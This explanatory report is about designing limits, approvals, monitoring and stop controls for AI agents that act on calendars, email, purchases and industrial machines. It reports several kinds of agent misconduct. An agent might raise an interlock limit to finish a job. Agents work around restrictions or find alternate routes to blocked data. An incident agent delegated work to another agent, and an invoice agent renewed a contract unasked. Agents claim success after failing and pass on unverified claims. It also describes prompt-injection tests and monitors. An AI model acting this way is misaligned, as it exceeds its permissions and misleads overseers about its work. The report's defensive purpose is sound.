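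Neither the CISA guidance nor any of these studies reports an accident traced to a language-model agent, but this doesn't show that the agents are safe. Fourteen runs without an accident are too few to rule out even a 19% chance of an accident in each run. Also, a company that found a wrong setpoint after an accident might not publish whether a person or an agent had entered it.

### The case for automation

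Companies also have to consider what happens without the agent. Vyas and Mercangöz cite a forecast that 2.1 million US manufacturing jobs could be unfilled by 2030. They argue that many operating errors happen because people rely on memory or depart from procedures under stress. Rare faults are especially difficult because few operators have seen them and dozens of alarms may go off at once.

Safety engineers often estimate human error with HEART, a method Jeremy Williams introduced in the 1980s. Its rough starting estimate is an error rate of about 0.3% when someone changes the state of a system by following a procedure with some checking. The rate is 2% for a quick routine task and 55% for an unfamiliar task done in a hurry with no real idea of the consequences. Engineers adjust these figures for each workplace.

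Suppose a plant needs 100 setpoint changes a day, or 36,500 a year. A person who made 3 errors per 1,000 changes would make about 110 errors a year. If one in 30 of those were dangerous, there would be about 3.7 dangerous errors a year. An agent would be safer than that person if fewer than one in 10,000 of its changes were dangerous.

An agent may adjust the plant far more often than a person would, which could cancel out the benefit of a lower failure rate.

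It is also unclear whether agents would handle rare faults, where operators most need help, better than people do. The simulated tests covered faults that engineers had already described, and performance on them varied greatly between models. CISA adds that operators who depend on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand. The plant would then have weaker backup when the agent failed.

### Safety integrity levels

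To decide how reliable an interlock must be, engineers compare how often an accident would happen without it to how often one would be acceptable. If a tank would overheat dangerously once a year and the owner accepts one such accident in 500 years, the interlock has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500.

Industrial standards group these requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives these ranges for interlocks that act only when something goes wrong:

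| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The tank's interlock would need SIL 2, which applies to the whole chain from sensor to shut-off valve. If the sensor fails 3 times in 1,000, the logic once and the valve 6 times, the chain fails about 10 times in 1,000. Better logic would hardly help, because the valve causes most of the failures.

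Technicians have to test an interlock regularly to find hidden failures such as a stuck valve. An agent that manages the maintenance calendar can weaken the interlock indirectly. If it keeps postponing the test, a stuck valve can go unnoticed for longer.

### What happens when the agent can change the interlock

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes a day to a machine, and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous:

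100 × 365 × 1/10,000 = 3.65 dangerous changes a year

An interlock that fails once in every 100 demands would let through 0.0365 of these a year, or one accident in about 27 years.

By this rough estimate, the agent would trigger the interlock more than three times a year. The standards treat an interlock as rarely used only if it has to act no more than once a year, so engineers would rate this one by its failures per hour instead. An interlock that was suitable when people ran the machine may therefore need a new assessment after an agent takes over.

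The calculation also assumes that the agent's error and the interlock's failure are independent. That assumption can fail if the agent has access to the interlock's settings, because one mistake can then cause both. If the agent misreads 1.5 hours of chemical dosing as 15, an interlock with a two-hour limit would stop the pump. But an agent that can change the limit may conclude that the setting is out of date and raise it to 15 hours to finish the job.

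Let q be the share of dangerous commands for which the agent has also disabled the interlock. The chance that a dangerous command causes an accident is then

q + (1 − q) × 0.01

| Share of dangerous commands with the interlock disabled (q) | Accidents per year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0365 | 27 years |
| 1% | 0.073 | 14 years |
| 10% | 0.40 | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 1.84 | 6.5 months |
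| 100% | 3.65 | 100 days |

Even if the interlock is disabled for only 1% of dangerous commands (q = 1%), accidents happen twice as often. At 10%, the agent would have to issue about one-tenth as many dangerous commands to bring the accident rate back to roughly its earlier level. Nobody could measure q by watching the plant, because ruling out a value above 1% would take about 300 dangerous commands without a disabled interlock, or about 82 years at 3.65 dangerous commands a year.

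Anthropic's finding that its models often work around restrictions suggests that q could be well above zero. The agent at the Korean plant kept requesting more after reaching its limit, but it could not raise the limit because it had no access to the program that enforced it. Denying the agent access to the interlock's settings also helps if an attacker takes control of the agent.

An agent and an interlock can also fail together without such access. If both use the same temperature sensor and it reads 30 degrees too low, the agent will turn up the heat and the interlock won't shut it off. A false reading from a single sensor contributed to each of the 737 MAX crashes in a similar way. The reviewer has to check both what the agent can change and what it shares with the interlock, including sensors, networks and power supplies.

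### The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners

CISA and Australia's cyber security agency wrote their guidance with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. They published it on 3 December 2025. It is voluntary and meant for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water, but much of it also applies to a factory or a large building.

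The agencies' clearest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can invent false information. They also advise operators to limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it.

Before connecting any AI, a company should check whether established technology would do the job. The comparison between language models and a PID controller supports this advice. The company should test the AI away from production, first in simple simulations and later with real control hardware. If the AI fails, the plant must be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

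Some of the advice would also improve an inventory of what an agent can change. The agencies want the AI's actions logged under its own identity, so that nobody confuses them with an operator's. They recommend sending data out of the plant instead of giving outside AI systems permanent access to it. They also advise buyers to ask equipment suppliers about built-in AI and to insist on being able to switch it off. Otherwise, a software update might add AI that makes decisions for a machine without the company's approval.

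The guidance is less helpful for deciding which changes affect safety. Lowering the hot-water target to 40 °C to save energy can make residents ill. Raising a reactor's feed rate to increase production can become dangerous if its cooling starts to fail. Before an agent is given access to a setpoint, someone who knows the process has to work out whether any value in the permitted range could be dangerous, including during start-up, maintenance or a fault.

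## Limiting what an agent can do with each actuator

A designer can limit an actuator in six main ways: leave it out, replace a general-purpose tool with a narrow one, restrict the credential, cap amounts and rates, hold actions as drafts, or require approval. It makes sense to try them in that order, because a missing tool or a spending cap works even when no one is paying attention, while drafts and approvals depend on someone reading them.

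### Why an instruction in the prompt is a weak limit

The easiest limit to add is a written instruction telling the agent what not to do. The model reads this instruction in the same stream of text as everything else, so the instruction makes an action less likely but can't prevent it. The software around the model may lose the instruction, as apparently happened in the OpenClaw inbox deletion, or an attacker may add text that contradicts it.

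A limit outside the model applies to the action itself, whatever the model has read. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and advises companies to put each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls. A spending limit, for example, belongs in the payment system.

Yang and colleagues told agents to prefer tools with fewer permissions and to retry before using more powerful ones. This reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools, but it helped less once the limited tools started returning errors. Extra training worked better. After it, a small model, Qwen3-8B, overreached in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%.

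In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested coding agents with and without a one-page file of rules. A separate program, the gate, stood between the agents and an imitation online service and rejected forbidden requests. Agents attempted such requests in 5 of 90 steps, three without the rules and two with them, and the gate blocked them all. When there was no gate and the file contained only neutral text, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. These numbers are too small to show whether the rules helped, and because of a setup error, Dhuri never tested the rules at this service without the gate.

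One of the rules also conflicted with the tasks, and it lowered the score of the agent that followed it, Codex CLI, from 99.0% to 67.7% on tests of its finished code. Instructions are still worth writing for limits that software can't easily express, such as not sending a rent reminder to a tenant who has just been bereaved.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as one of several principles for designing secure computers. They argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a permission. They also advised designers to start from no access and add what is needed, because if a designer forgets a permission, the program is refused access and somebody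 notices.

The rule is easiest to follow when someone can work out in advance what a program will do, but an agent decides on its steps as it goes. Suppose the manager of the 200 flats asks her agent to sort out Thursday's boiler visit. It reads the calendar, finds that the contractor has emailed about a missing part, and needs to order it. With only calendar access, the agent could not have read the email. But if she had granted everything it might need, it would have a purchasing account even on the many days when it only has to reschedule a visit.

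*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that estimates of which permissions a task needs can be too narrow or too broad. The manager could instead grant each permission when the need arises, but then someone has to judge whether the need is real, because the email about the missing part might come from an attacker who sells parts.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides the rule for limiting an agent into five levels. For an email assistant, these are which mail tools it can see, whether the current step needs one, which recipient and text it may use, how much of the mailbox a search returns, and what it may pass on to another agent.

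An agent can extend its reach without any new permission by passing work to another agent. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, describes an agent the company uses during security incidents. It could read logs, post in Slack and draft documents. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident the agent found the cause, noticed that no person had arrived, and asked a second agent over Slack to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. Clinton concludes that companies should limit an agent's access and actions instead of relying on the apparent limits of today's model.

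### Leaving the actuator out

Removing an actuator stops the agent from misusing it, whether by mistake or under an attacker's influence. The company also loses all of the actuator's benefit, so removal suits actuators that the job rarely needs. It fails if the agent can produce the same effect another way.

A designer can often remove one operation from a tool instead of removing the whole tool. Clinton recommends this for the failures a company fears most, so a company whose worst outcome is a deleted database would remove "delete" from the tool. He warns that a browser or command line can give the agent another way to perform the removed operation.

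Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) helps decide what to leave out. It lists three properties:

- The agent processes input that an attacker could have written.
- The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session until software can reliably detect prompt injection. If the job requires all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

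The rule builds on Willison's warning about data theft but also covers harmful changes. A purchasing account is a sensitive system, so an agent that reads the open web and can place orders has all three properties even if it holds no secrets.

Meta suggests that an email assistant read only mail from trusted senders, work without private data, or have a person check its drafts to untrusted recipients. The manager's assistant has to read tenants' mail and look up their records, so checking drafts is the practical choice. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a task. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens private files.

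Meta says the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes. If a trusted contractor sends the note with the faint decimal point, an agent that reads only trusted mail can still misread 1.5 hours as 15.

### Hiding risky tools until the agent needs them

A designer can also give an agent an actuator only for the step that requires it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested a program that does this. Someone first labels each tool with its risk, what it needs, what it produces and which facts must be established before the agent may use it. Sending an email, for example, requires a confirmed recipient.

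At each step the program plans a route to the goal and picks out the tools needed next. It then shows the agent a tool only if

the tool's risk is low, or α ⊆ s

where α is the set of facts that authorise the tool and s is the set of facts established so far. An agent that has to summarise an email therefore never sees the "send" tool. An agent that has to reply sees it only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

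The program also prefers safer routes. It gives each route the score

number of steps + λ × total risk

and takes the lowest. A low-risk tool counts as 0, a medium-risk one as 1 and a high-risk one as 4. With λ set at 2, one high-risk step counts as much as eight extra steps. With λ at 0.5 it counts as much as only two, and the program kept planning shortcuts that it then had to block, so half the tasks that needed a risky tool failed.

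The tests used 182 tasks and about 100 imitation tools for calendars, email and files. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent had authority to use it. Iyer and Babu attacked each of these 80 tasks with three differently worded prompt injections, 240 attacks in all. The agent was a simple program that always obeyed the attacker if the program could see the risky tool. It completed every task under all five methods in the table.

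| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Any that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| Those needed next | 0.20 | 25% |
| Those needed next and authorised (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% |

The last two methods show almost the same number of risky tools, so the improvement comes from when a tool appears. Seven language models gave the same result, 25% without the authorisation check and 0% with it.

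This result follows partly from the test's design, because no agent can call a tool that the software withholds. Iyer and Babu wrote the tools, tasks and attacks themselves, and the 25% matches the 20 of 80 tasks that they designed with a dangerous shortcut. They also made the models pick a tool at each step where possible, which may explain why all seven had identical scores.

When the attackers could forge the authorising fact, for instance by making an email count as proof that the recipient was confirmed, their success rate went back up to 25%. The method doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool after authorisation, for example by sending the wrong file to a confirmed recipient. It also depends on every tool being labelled correctly, and its extra steps made the language models process about 17% more text.

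### Narrow tools and restricted credentials

If the agent needs an actuator all the time, the designer can limit what that actuator can do. A tool that only adds visits to one calendar can't cancel a series of visits or invite strangers. It can still add the wrong visit, and each new kind of job needs more programming.

A restricted credential limits what the tool can do if its code is faulty or someone steals the key. The assistant might get its own account, access to one calendar instead of three, and a key that expires when the task ends. OpenAI advises against long-lived or shared keys for agents. It also points out that a key the agent has already issued to another service may keep working after the agent is stopped.

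Clinton describes keeping credentials out of the agent's working environment. The agent sends its request to a separate program, which adds the key and passes the request on, so a hostile web page can't trick the agent into revealing a key. The page could still trick the agent into making a request that the key permits.

When tight permissions block an agent, it often looks for another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents do this by design. An agent that can't open a contractor's file may find a copy in an old email, so the designer has to restrict every route to the same data. The designer should also let the agent request access, so that people aren't tempted to grant everything in advance.

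### Caps on amounts and rates

Besides limiting the money an agent can spend per order and over a period, a designer can limit how fast it acts. If the agent can contact r people an hour and someone checks on it every T hours, a fault can reach at most

r × T people

before a person has a chance to notice. With a limit of 20 an hour and a check every four hours, that is 80. The limit has to count recipients instead of messages, because one message to a mailing list can reach all 200 households.

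Caps stop floods of messages, runaway loops and very large mistakes, but they allow small mistakes. They can also delay urgent actions in an emergency. If a pipe bursts and the agent has to warn several hundred people, a limit of 20 recipients an hour would delay the last warning by most of a day, so a person needs a quick way to lift the limit.

A payment can also be within its cap and still commit the company to something nobody intended. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that finds the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it to keep working. The supplier and the amount are both allowed, but the agent has entered into a contract, which was never part of its job. A purchasing tool that rejects new commitments would stop this, while a lower cap might not.

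### Holding actions as drafts

An agent limited to drafts does all the preparation, and a person carries out the last step. It can fill a shopping cart, write an email or put visits on a separate "proposed" calendar, but it has no tool to pay, send or confirm. Clinton recommends drafts as the default for an agent that uses web search results when writing email.

A draft shows the reviewer the finished message or order, which is easier to judge than a description of an action. She can also read twenty drafts together when she has time. Drafts stop wrong messages and orders from taking effect if she notices the mistake. She would probably catch a promise to let a tenant keep a dog, but would probably miss a wrong meter reading.

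Requiring a person to approve an agent's drafts causes delays. An email written at midnight waits until morning, a price may expire before anyone approves the purchase, and a job in which each step depends on a reply takes much longer. Waiting for approval is also too slow for equipment that needs a response within minutes.

### How often people approve dangerous actions

An approval gate requires the agent to stop and ask for approval before a particular action. The gate can cover actions that nobody foresaw, and a good reviewer can use knowledge the software lacks, but the reviewer has to pay attention.

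Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and at some point saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

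These results favoured a product change that Anthropic wanted to make. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, and people may take more care with their own files. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because the stakes were low from the start.

The information in an approval request affects how people respond to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers were each given 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copied the full invoice data into a file and asked to send it. The tool and the recipient were both allowed, so only someone who knew where the file came from could see the problem.

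| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. With only 20 volunteers for each version, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even the best version let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

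Letting people write their own rules in advance may not help either. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent then asked, they approved 67%. Some may have wanted the insurance, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

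Some people stop reading an agent's permission requests or switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear.

Approval belongs on rare, expensive actions, where it saves more than it costs. In the earlier expected-loss example, the agent sends 5,000 emails a year, 10 of which contain an error costing $200. If a reviewer spends 16 seconds on each email and her time costs $1 a minute, checking them costs about $1,330 a year. If she catches 45% of the errors, as the volunteers did with short descriptions, she saves only $900. Checking the 500 purchases costs about $130 and saves $2,250, because the one wrong order a year costs $5,000. Even if she catches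 only 5% of errors, she saves $250 on purchases, which is still more than the checking costs, but just $100 on emails. Each unnecessary request also makes her less likely to catch a serious error.

### Automated checks in place of approval

Another program can review actions instead. In Claude Code, a language model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it with an excuse. In Anthropic's experiment, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%.

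The check does worse on real mistakes by agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 agent actions that went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

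Anthropic says the check doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high, yet in October 2026 the company announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps for individuals and small teams. The published results cover only coding, though, so an automated check on email or purchases needs its own test.

Combining an automated check with human approval doesn't guarantee a better result. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model screened the agent's actions and passed all seven unrequested ones to users, who approved 46% of them. If nobody should ever approve an action, the software should block it without asking.

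Firm limits on what an agent can do also reduce how often it asks for permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that running commands inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%.

### How many agents have safeguards

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the broadest view of these limits in use. Claude classified a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's public API. Of these calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person seemed to be involved in 73%, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

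Although these averages are reassuring, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, and about 200,000 calls came from agents with no visible safeguard. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the calls. Checks against other data showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. Claude could also miss a safeguard in a customer's own software, and it couldn't tell real actions from tests. Irreversibility is especially hard to judge from a single call. For example, moving a meeting looks reversible, but it may not be once a guest has booked a train.

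The sample covers one company's models, and almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. Agents that send messages or control machines may be quite different.

The study also found that people let Claude Code act without any approval more often as they gain experience, from about 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% among those with around 750 sessions.

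Anthropic replies that experienced users still supervise their agents. They interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's interpretation is that they have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It also argues that a law requiring approval for every action would add work without necessarily adding safety, and the experiments on approval support this.

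But interruption protects people only if they see the mistake before it takes effect. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through editing a file and restore the old version, but can't stop an email the agent has already sent. Many interruptions also had little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more help.

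### Matching limits to actuators

The table suggests limits for an agent that helps run a building. The numbers are examples.

| Limit | Calendar | Messages | Purchases | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | Deleting a series | Automatic forwarding | Subscriptions and contracts | Safety limits and controller code |
| Narrow tool | Add or move one visit | Reply to the person who wrote | Reorder from a list of products | Change one setpoint |
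| Credential | One calendar, under the agent's own account | A mailbox without old correspondence | An account with a small balance | Write access to that setpoint only |
| Cap | 20 changes a day | 20 recipients an hour | Money and quantity, per order and per month | Range, size of each change and time between changes |
| Draft | Entries on a "proposed" calendar | New messages to outsiders | A filled cart | A recommendation to the operator |
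| Approval | Cancelling a visit with guests | Mailings to more than 20 people | A new supplier | Any change during start-up, maintenance or a fault |

A machine also needs an interlock that the agent can't change.

### Releasing an agent in stages

Clinton says Anthropic usually gives a new agent to a small group, watches what it does and then expands access. To make this more than a formality, the company has to decide in advance what would justify each expansion.

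The rule of three gives the number of trials. Suppose the manager would accept an expected loss of $1,000 a year from the agent's 5,000 emails, and each error costs $200. The highest acceptable failure rate p is

1,000 / (5,000 × 200) = 0.1%

and she needs about 3/p, or 3,000, emails without an error before she lets the agent send them unchecked. That is seven months of work, but drafts count towards the total if someone has checked each one properly.

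| Stage | What the agent does | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | Reads and recommends while people do the work | 300 recommendations on real work without a serious error, and no contact with any system missing from the inventory |
| 2. Drafts | Prepares actions for a person to release | 3/p drafts without an error, and reviewers catch at least 27 of 30 errors planted to test them |
| 3. Limited action | Carries out cheap, reversible actions alone, for a few users and under low caps | Three months without a serious error, and staff have practised stopping the agent and undoing its work |
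| 4. Wider use | Gains one operation or one higher cap at a time | Each further expansion needs its own trial under the old limit |

Some actions should stay in the second stage permanently. If the agent sends 100 customer mailings a year and a wrong one costs $9,220, the same $1,000 allowance again requires a failure rate of about 0.1%. Showing that the agent meets that rate would take nearly 2,800 mailings, or 28 years, so a person should keep releasing the mailings.

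When an agent's model is replaced, the count starts over, so the agent should go back to writing drafts even if its tools and permissions stay the same, as they did for Anthropic's incident agent.

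## Detecting, stopping and reversing wrong actions

Limits and approvals still let some wrong actions through. If a fault keeps producing them, the loss is roughly

wrong actions per minute × minutes until they stop × loss per wrong action

When an agent repeats a wrong action, the total loss is roughly the rate of actions multiplied by the time before the agent is stopped and the loss per action. A rate cap limits how often the agent acts, and a cap on amounts limits the loss per action. The time depends on how soon a person or a program notices the fault and can stop the agent. This calculation is of little use when a single action does all the damage, such as deleting a database. Stopping the agent is then too late, and the loss depends on whether anyone can restore the data and how long that takes.

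### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of software it had meant to delete. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg filled a customer's order by sending smaller orders to the market until a counter showed that the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

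In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, that server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. This is roughly 89,000 trades a minute, at an average loss of $115 each:

89,000 × 45 × $115 ≈ $460 million

Knight lost about $10 million a minute. If the loss had grown evenly, stopping after five minutes would have saved about $410 million.

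The first warnings came 89 minutes before the market opened, when Knight's software began emailing staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error. It sent 97 of these emails, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The monitoring screen raised no alarms and didn't show the limits, so the person watching had to know them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. Knight built up $6.65 billion in positions at about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit could have stopped the trading almost at once.

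Knight also had no rule on when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

Knight's system was conventional software that repeated one error very fast. A language model usually takes seconds to choose an action, so a single agent is much slower unless it writes a program to act for it. Its errors can also vary, which makes them harder to recognise. Any company that runs an agent could make Knight's other mistakes: nobody read the warnings, no program enforced the limit, and staff looked for the cause before disconnecting the system.

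### What to record

For each action, a useful log records the instruction that led to it, the tool and exact inputs, the credential used, the time, the state before the change and the reply. It should also show separately whether the agent requested the action and whether the other system carried it out. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tests agents with faults in which a service completes an action but its reply never arrives. Such a fault can cause a purchasing agent to place the same order twice.

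*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, notes that undoing an action depends on what the software recorded at the time. The state before the action is the easiest item to leave out of the log and the hardest to reconstruct later. The log must also be stored where the agent can't edit it.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested how much good records help by injecting ten kinds of fault into an agent's actions. Giving each action a fixed reference prevented duplicates in the cases compared. But without a lasting record, some actions left effects the software could not account for, and without a later comparison against the other system, some outcomes stayed unclear. With all the protections in place, the agent completed about one-seventh as many actions in a given time. A company might accept that slowdown for payments, where a few seconds rarely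 matter, and keep a simpler log for drafts.

### Signals of trouble

Bursts of activity are the easiest signal to detect. Suppose an agent sends 5,000 emails a year over 2,000 working hours, an average of 2.5 an hour. If the emails were independent, an hour with ten or more would occur by chance only about once in two years, so an alarm set at ten would give few false alarms. Real emails cluster, for instance when a pipe breaks, so the manager should test the threshold on past logs first, because staff will soon ignore an alarm that goes off every week.

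Other warning signs are a repeat of the same order within a day, a recipient the company has never written to, and an amount outside last year's range. The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left its router with those that had entered. A purchasing tool can similarly compare each order with the original request, which would catch an order for 960 air filters when the request was for 40.

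Watching individual calls misses some failures. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes jobs in which an action is missing, happens twice or persists after a cancellation, although the calls succeeded. A daily comparison of requests, orders and payments would reveal many of these failures. It would probably miss an isolated mistake within the usual range, so someone also has to check a sample of finished work.

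For an expensive actuator, the alarm should pause the agent automatically. An email to the manager is enough for a calendar.

### Why an agent's own report is poor evidence

Agents often report success after they have failed. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models 30 tasks involving real files and databases and deliberately broke some of the tools. In 17.3% of 2,100 runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. None of the four is among today's strongest models.

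The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned incomplete data, agents gave false answers in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when it refused access. Missing data is harder to notice than a refusal. In one case, an agent received only half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a second model as a monitor, with code that compared the figures in each answer with what the tools had returned. False answers fell to 10.8%, and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Such a check can still miss the sales error, because the agent had correctly added up the rows it received.

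*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that announce when they have finished a task in AppWorld, a test built on everyday apps. The agents claimed success in 75.8% of their failures, and AI judges often accepted these claims because of the confident wording. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done".

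A supervising agent may repeat another agent's error instead of catching it. Anthropic acknowledges that its Opus 5 model can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Detecting a wrong action, like testing an agent, depends on checking the state of the calendar, the account or the machine itself.

### How a stop control should work

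*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, concludes that stopping an agent requires controls the agent can't alter, disable or bypass, unlike the messages that failed to stop the OpenClaw inbox deletion.

A good place for the stop control is the program that passes the agent's requests to its tools. Once someone presses stop, that program blocks new actions. The next step is to revoke the agent's credentials, in case it has another way to reach its tools, and then to cancel its scheduled jobs and queued messages. Ending the agent's process can come last, because that alone would leave the scheduled jobs running. Any agents it has started also need to be stopped. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking one permission should automatically cancel every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents.

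A full stop isn't always necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a range of responses, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it and finally shutting it down. The building manager could pause purchases after a strange order but leave the calendar running.

At least two people should be able to use the stop control from a phone without asking permission. It also needs a login, because otherwise an outsider could halt the company's work. *The Law of Stop* reports that agents may obey a stop command without checking who sent it.

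Staff need to practise using the stop control and time how long it takes to stop the agent. If an agent can message 20 people an hour and stopping it takes 45 minutes, 15 more people may get a wrong message after someone notices the problem.

The drill should interrupt the agent in the middle of a job, because a stop can leave work half finished. Suppose the agent is moving a contractor's visit. If it cancels the old booking first, a stop before it makes the new one leaves no visit booked. Making the new booking first risks leaving two bookings instead, which is easier to notice and correct. The designer should choose a safe order for each kind of job, and the stop control should give the manager a list of unfinished jobs.

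### Why cutting the power may not make a machine safe

Stopping an agent and stopping the machine it controls are separate decisions. If someone cuts the power to a crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet, the load falls. If a chemical reaction gives off heat, cutting the power may stop the cooling pump while the reaction continues.

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three kinds of stop. The first cuts the power immediately, the second brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, and the third brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. Engineers also choose whether each valve opens or closes when the power fails. For example, springs may open a cooling valve and close a fuel valve.

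For an agent that changes setpoints, the usual safe response is to remove its write access and let the ordinary controller keep running. The controller must then switch to a setpoint that someone has chosen in advance, because the agent's last one may be the mistake. If the agent has set a dosing pump to run for 15 hours, revoking the agent's credentials leaves the pump running.

*Law at the Speed of AI* suggests narrowing an agent's authority where revoking it entirely would cause significant loss. This is reasonable if nothing else can run the process, but it leaves a suspect agent in control of part of a machine, which is another reason to follow CISA's advice to keep a way to run the equipment without AI.

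### Undoing, compensating and living with the result

Once the wrong actions have stopped, someone has to repair their effects by restoring the earlier state or compensating for the loss with a refund or correction. Neither can bring back the dentist's cancelled day, though the company may owe money for it.

*Revisable by Design* points out that software can always restore an agent's memory to an earlier point, but can only partly restore the outside world. Restoring only the memory is dangerous, because an agent reset to Monday won't remember an order it placed on Tuesday and may place it again.

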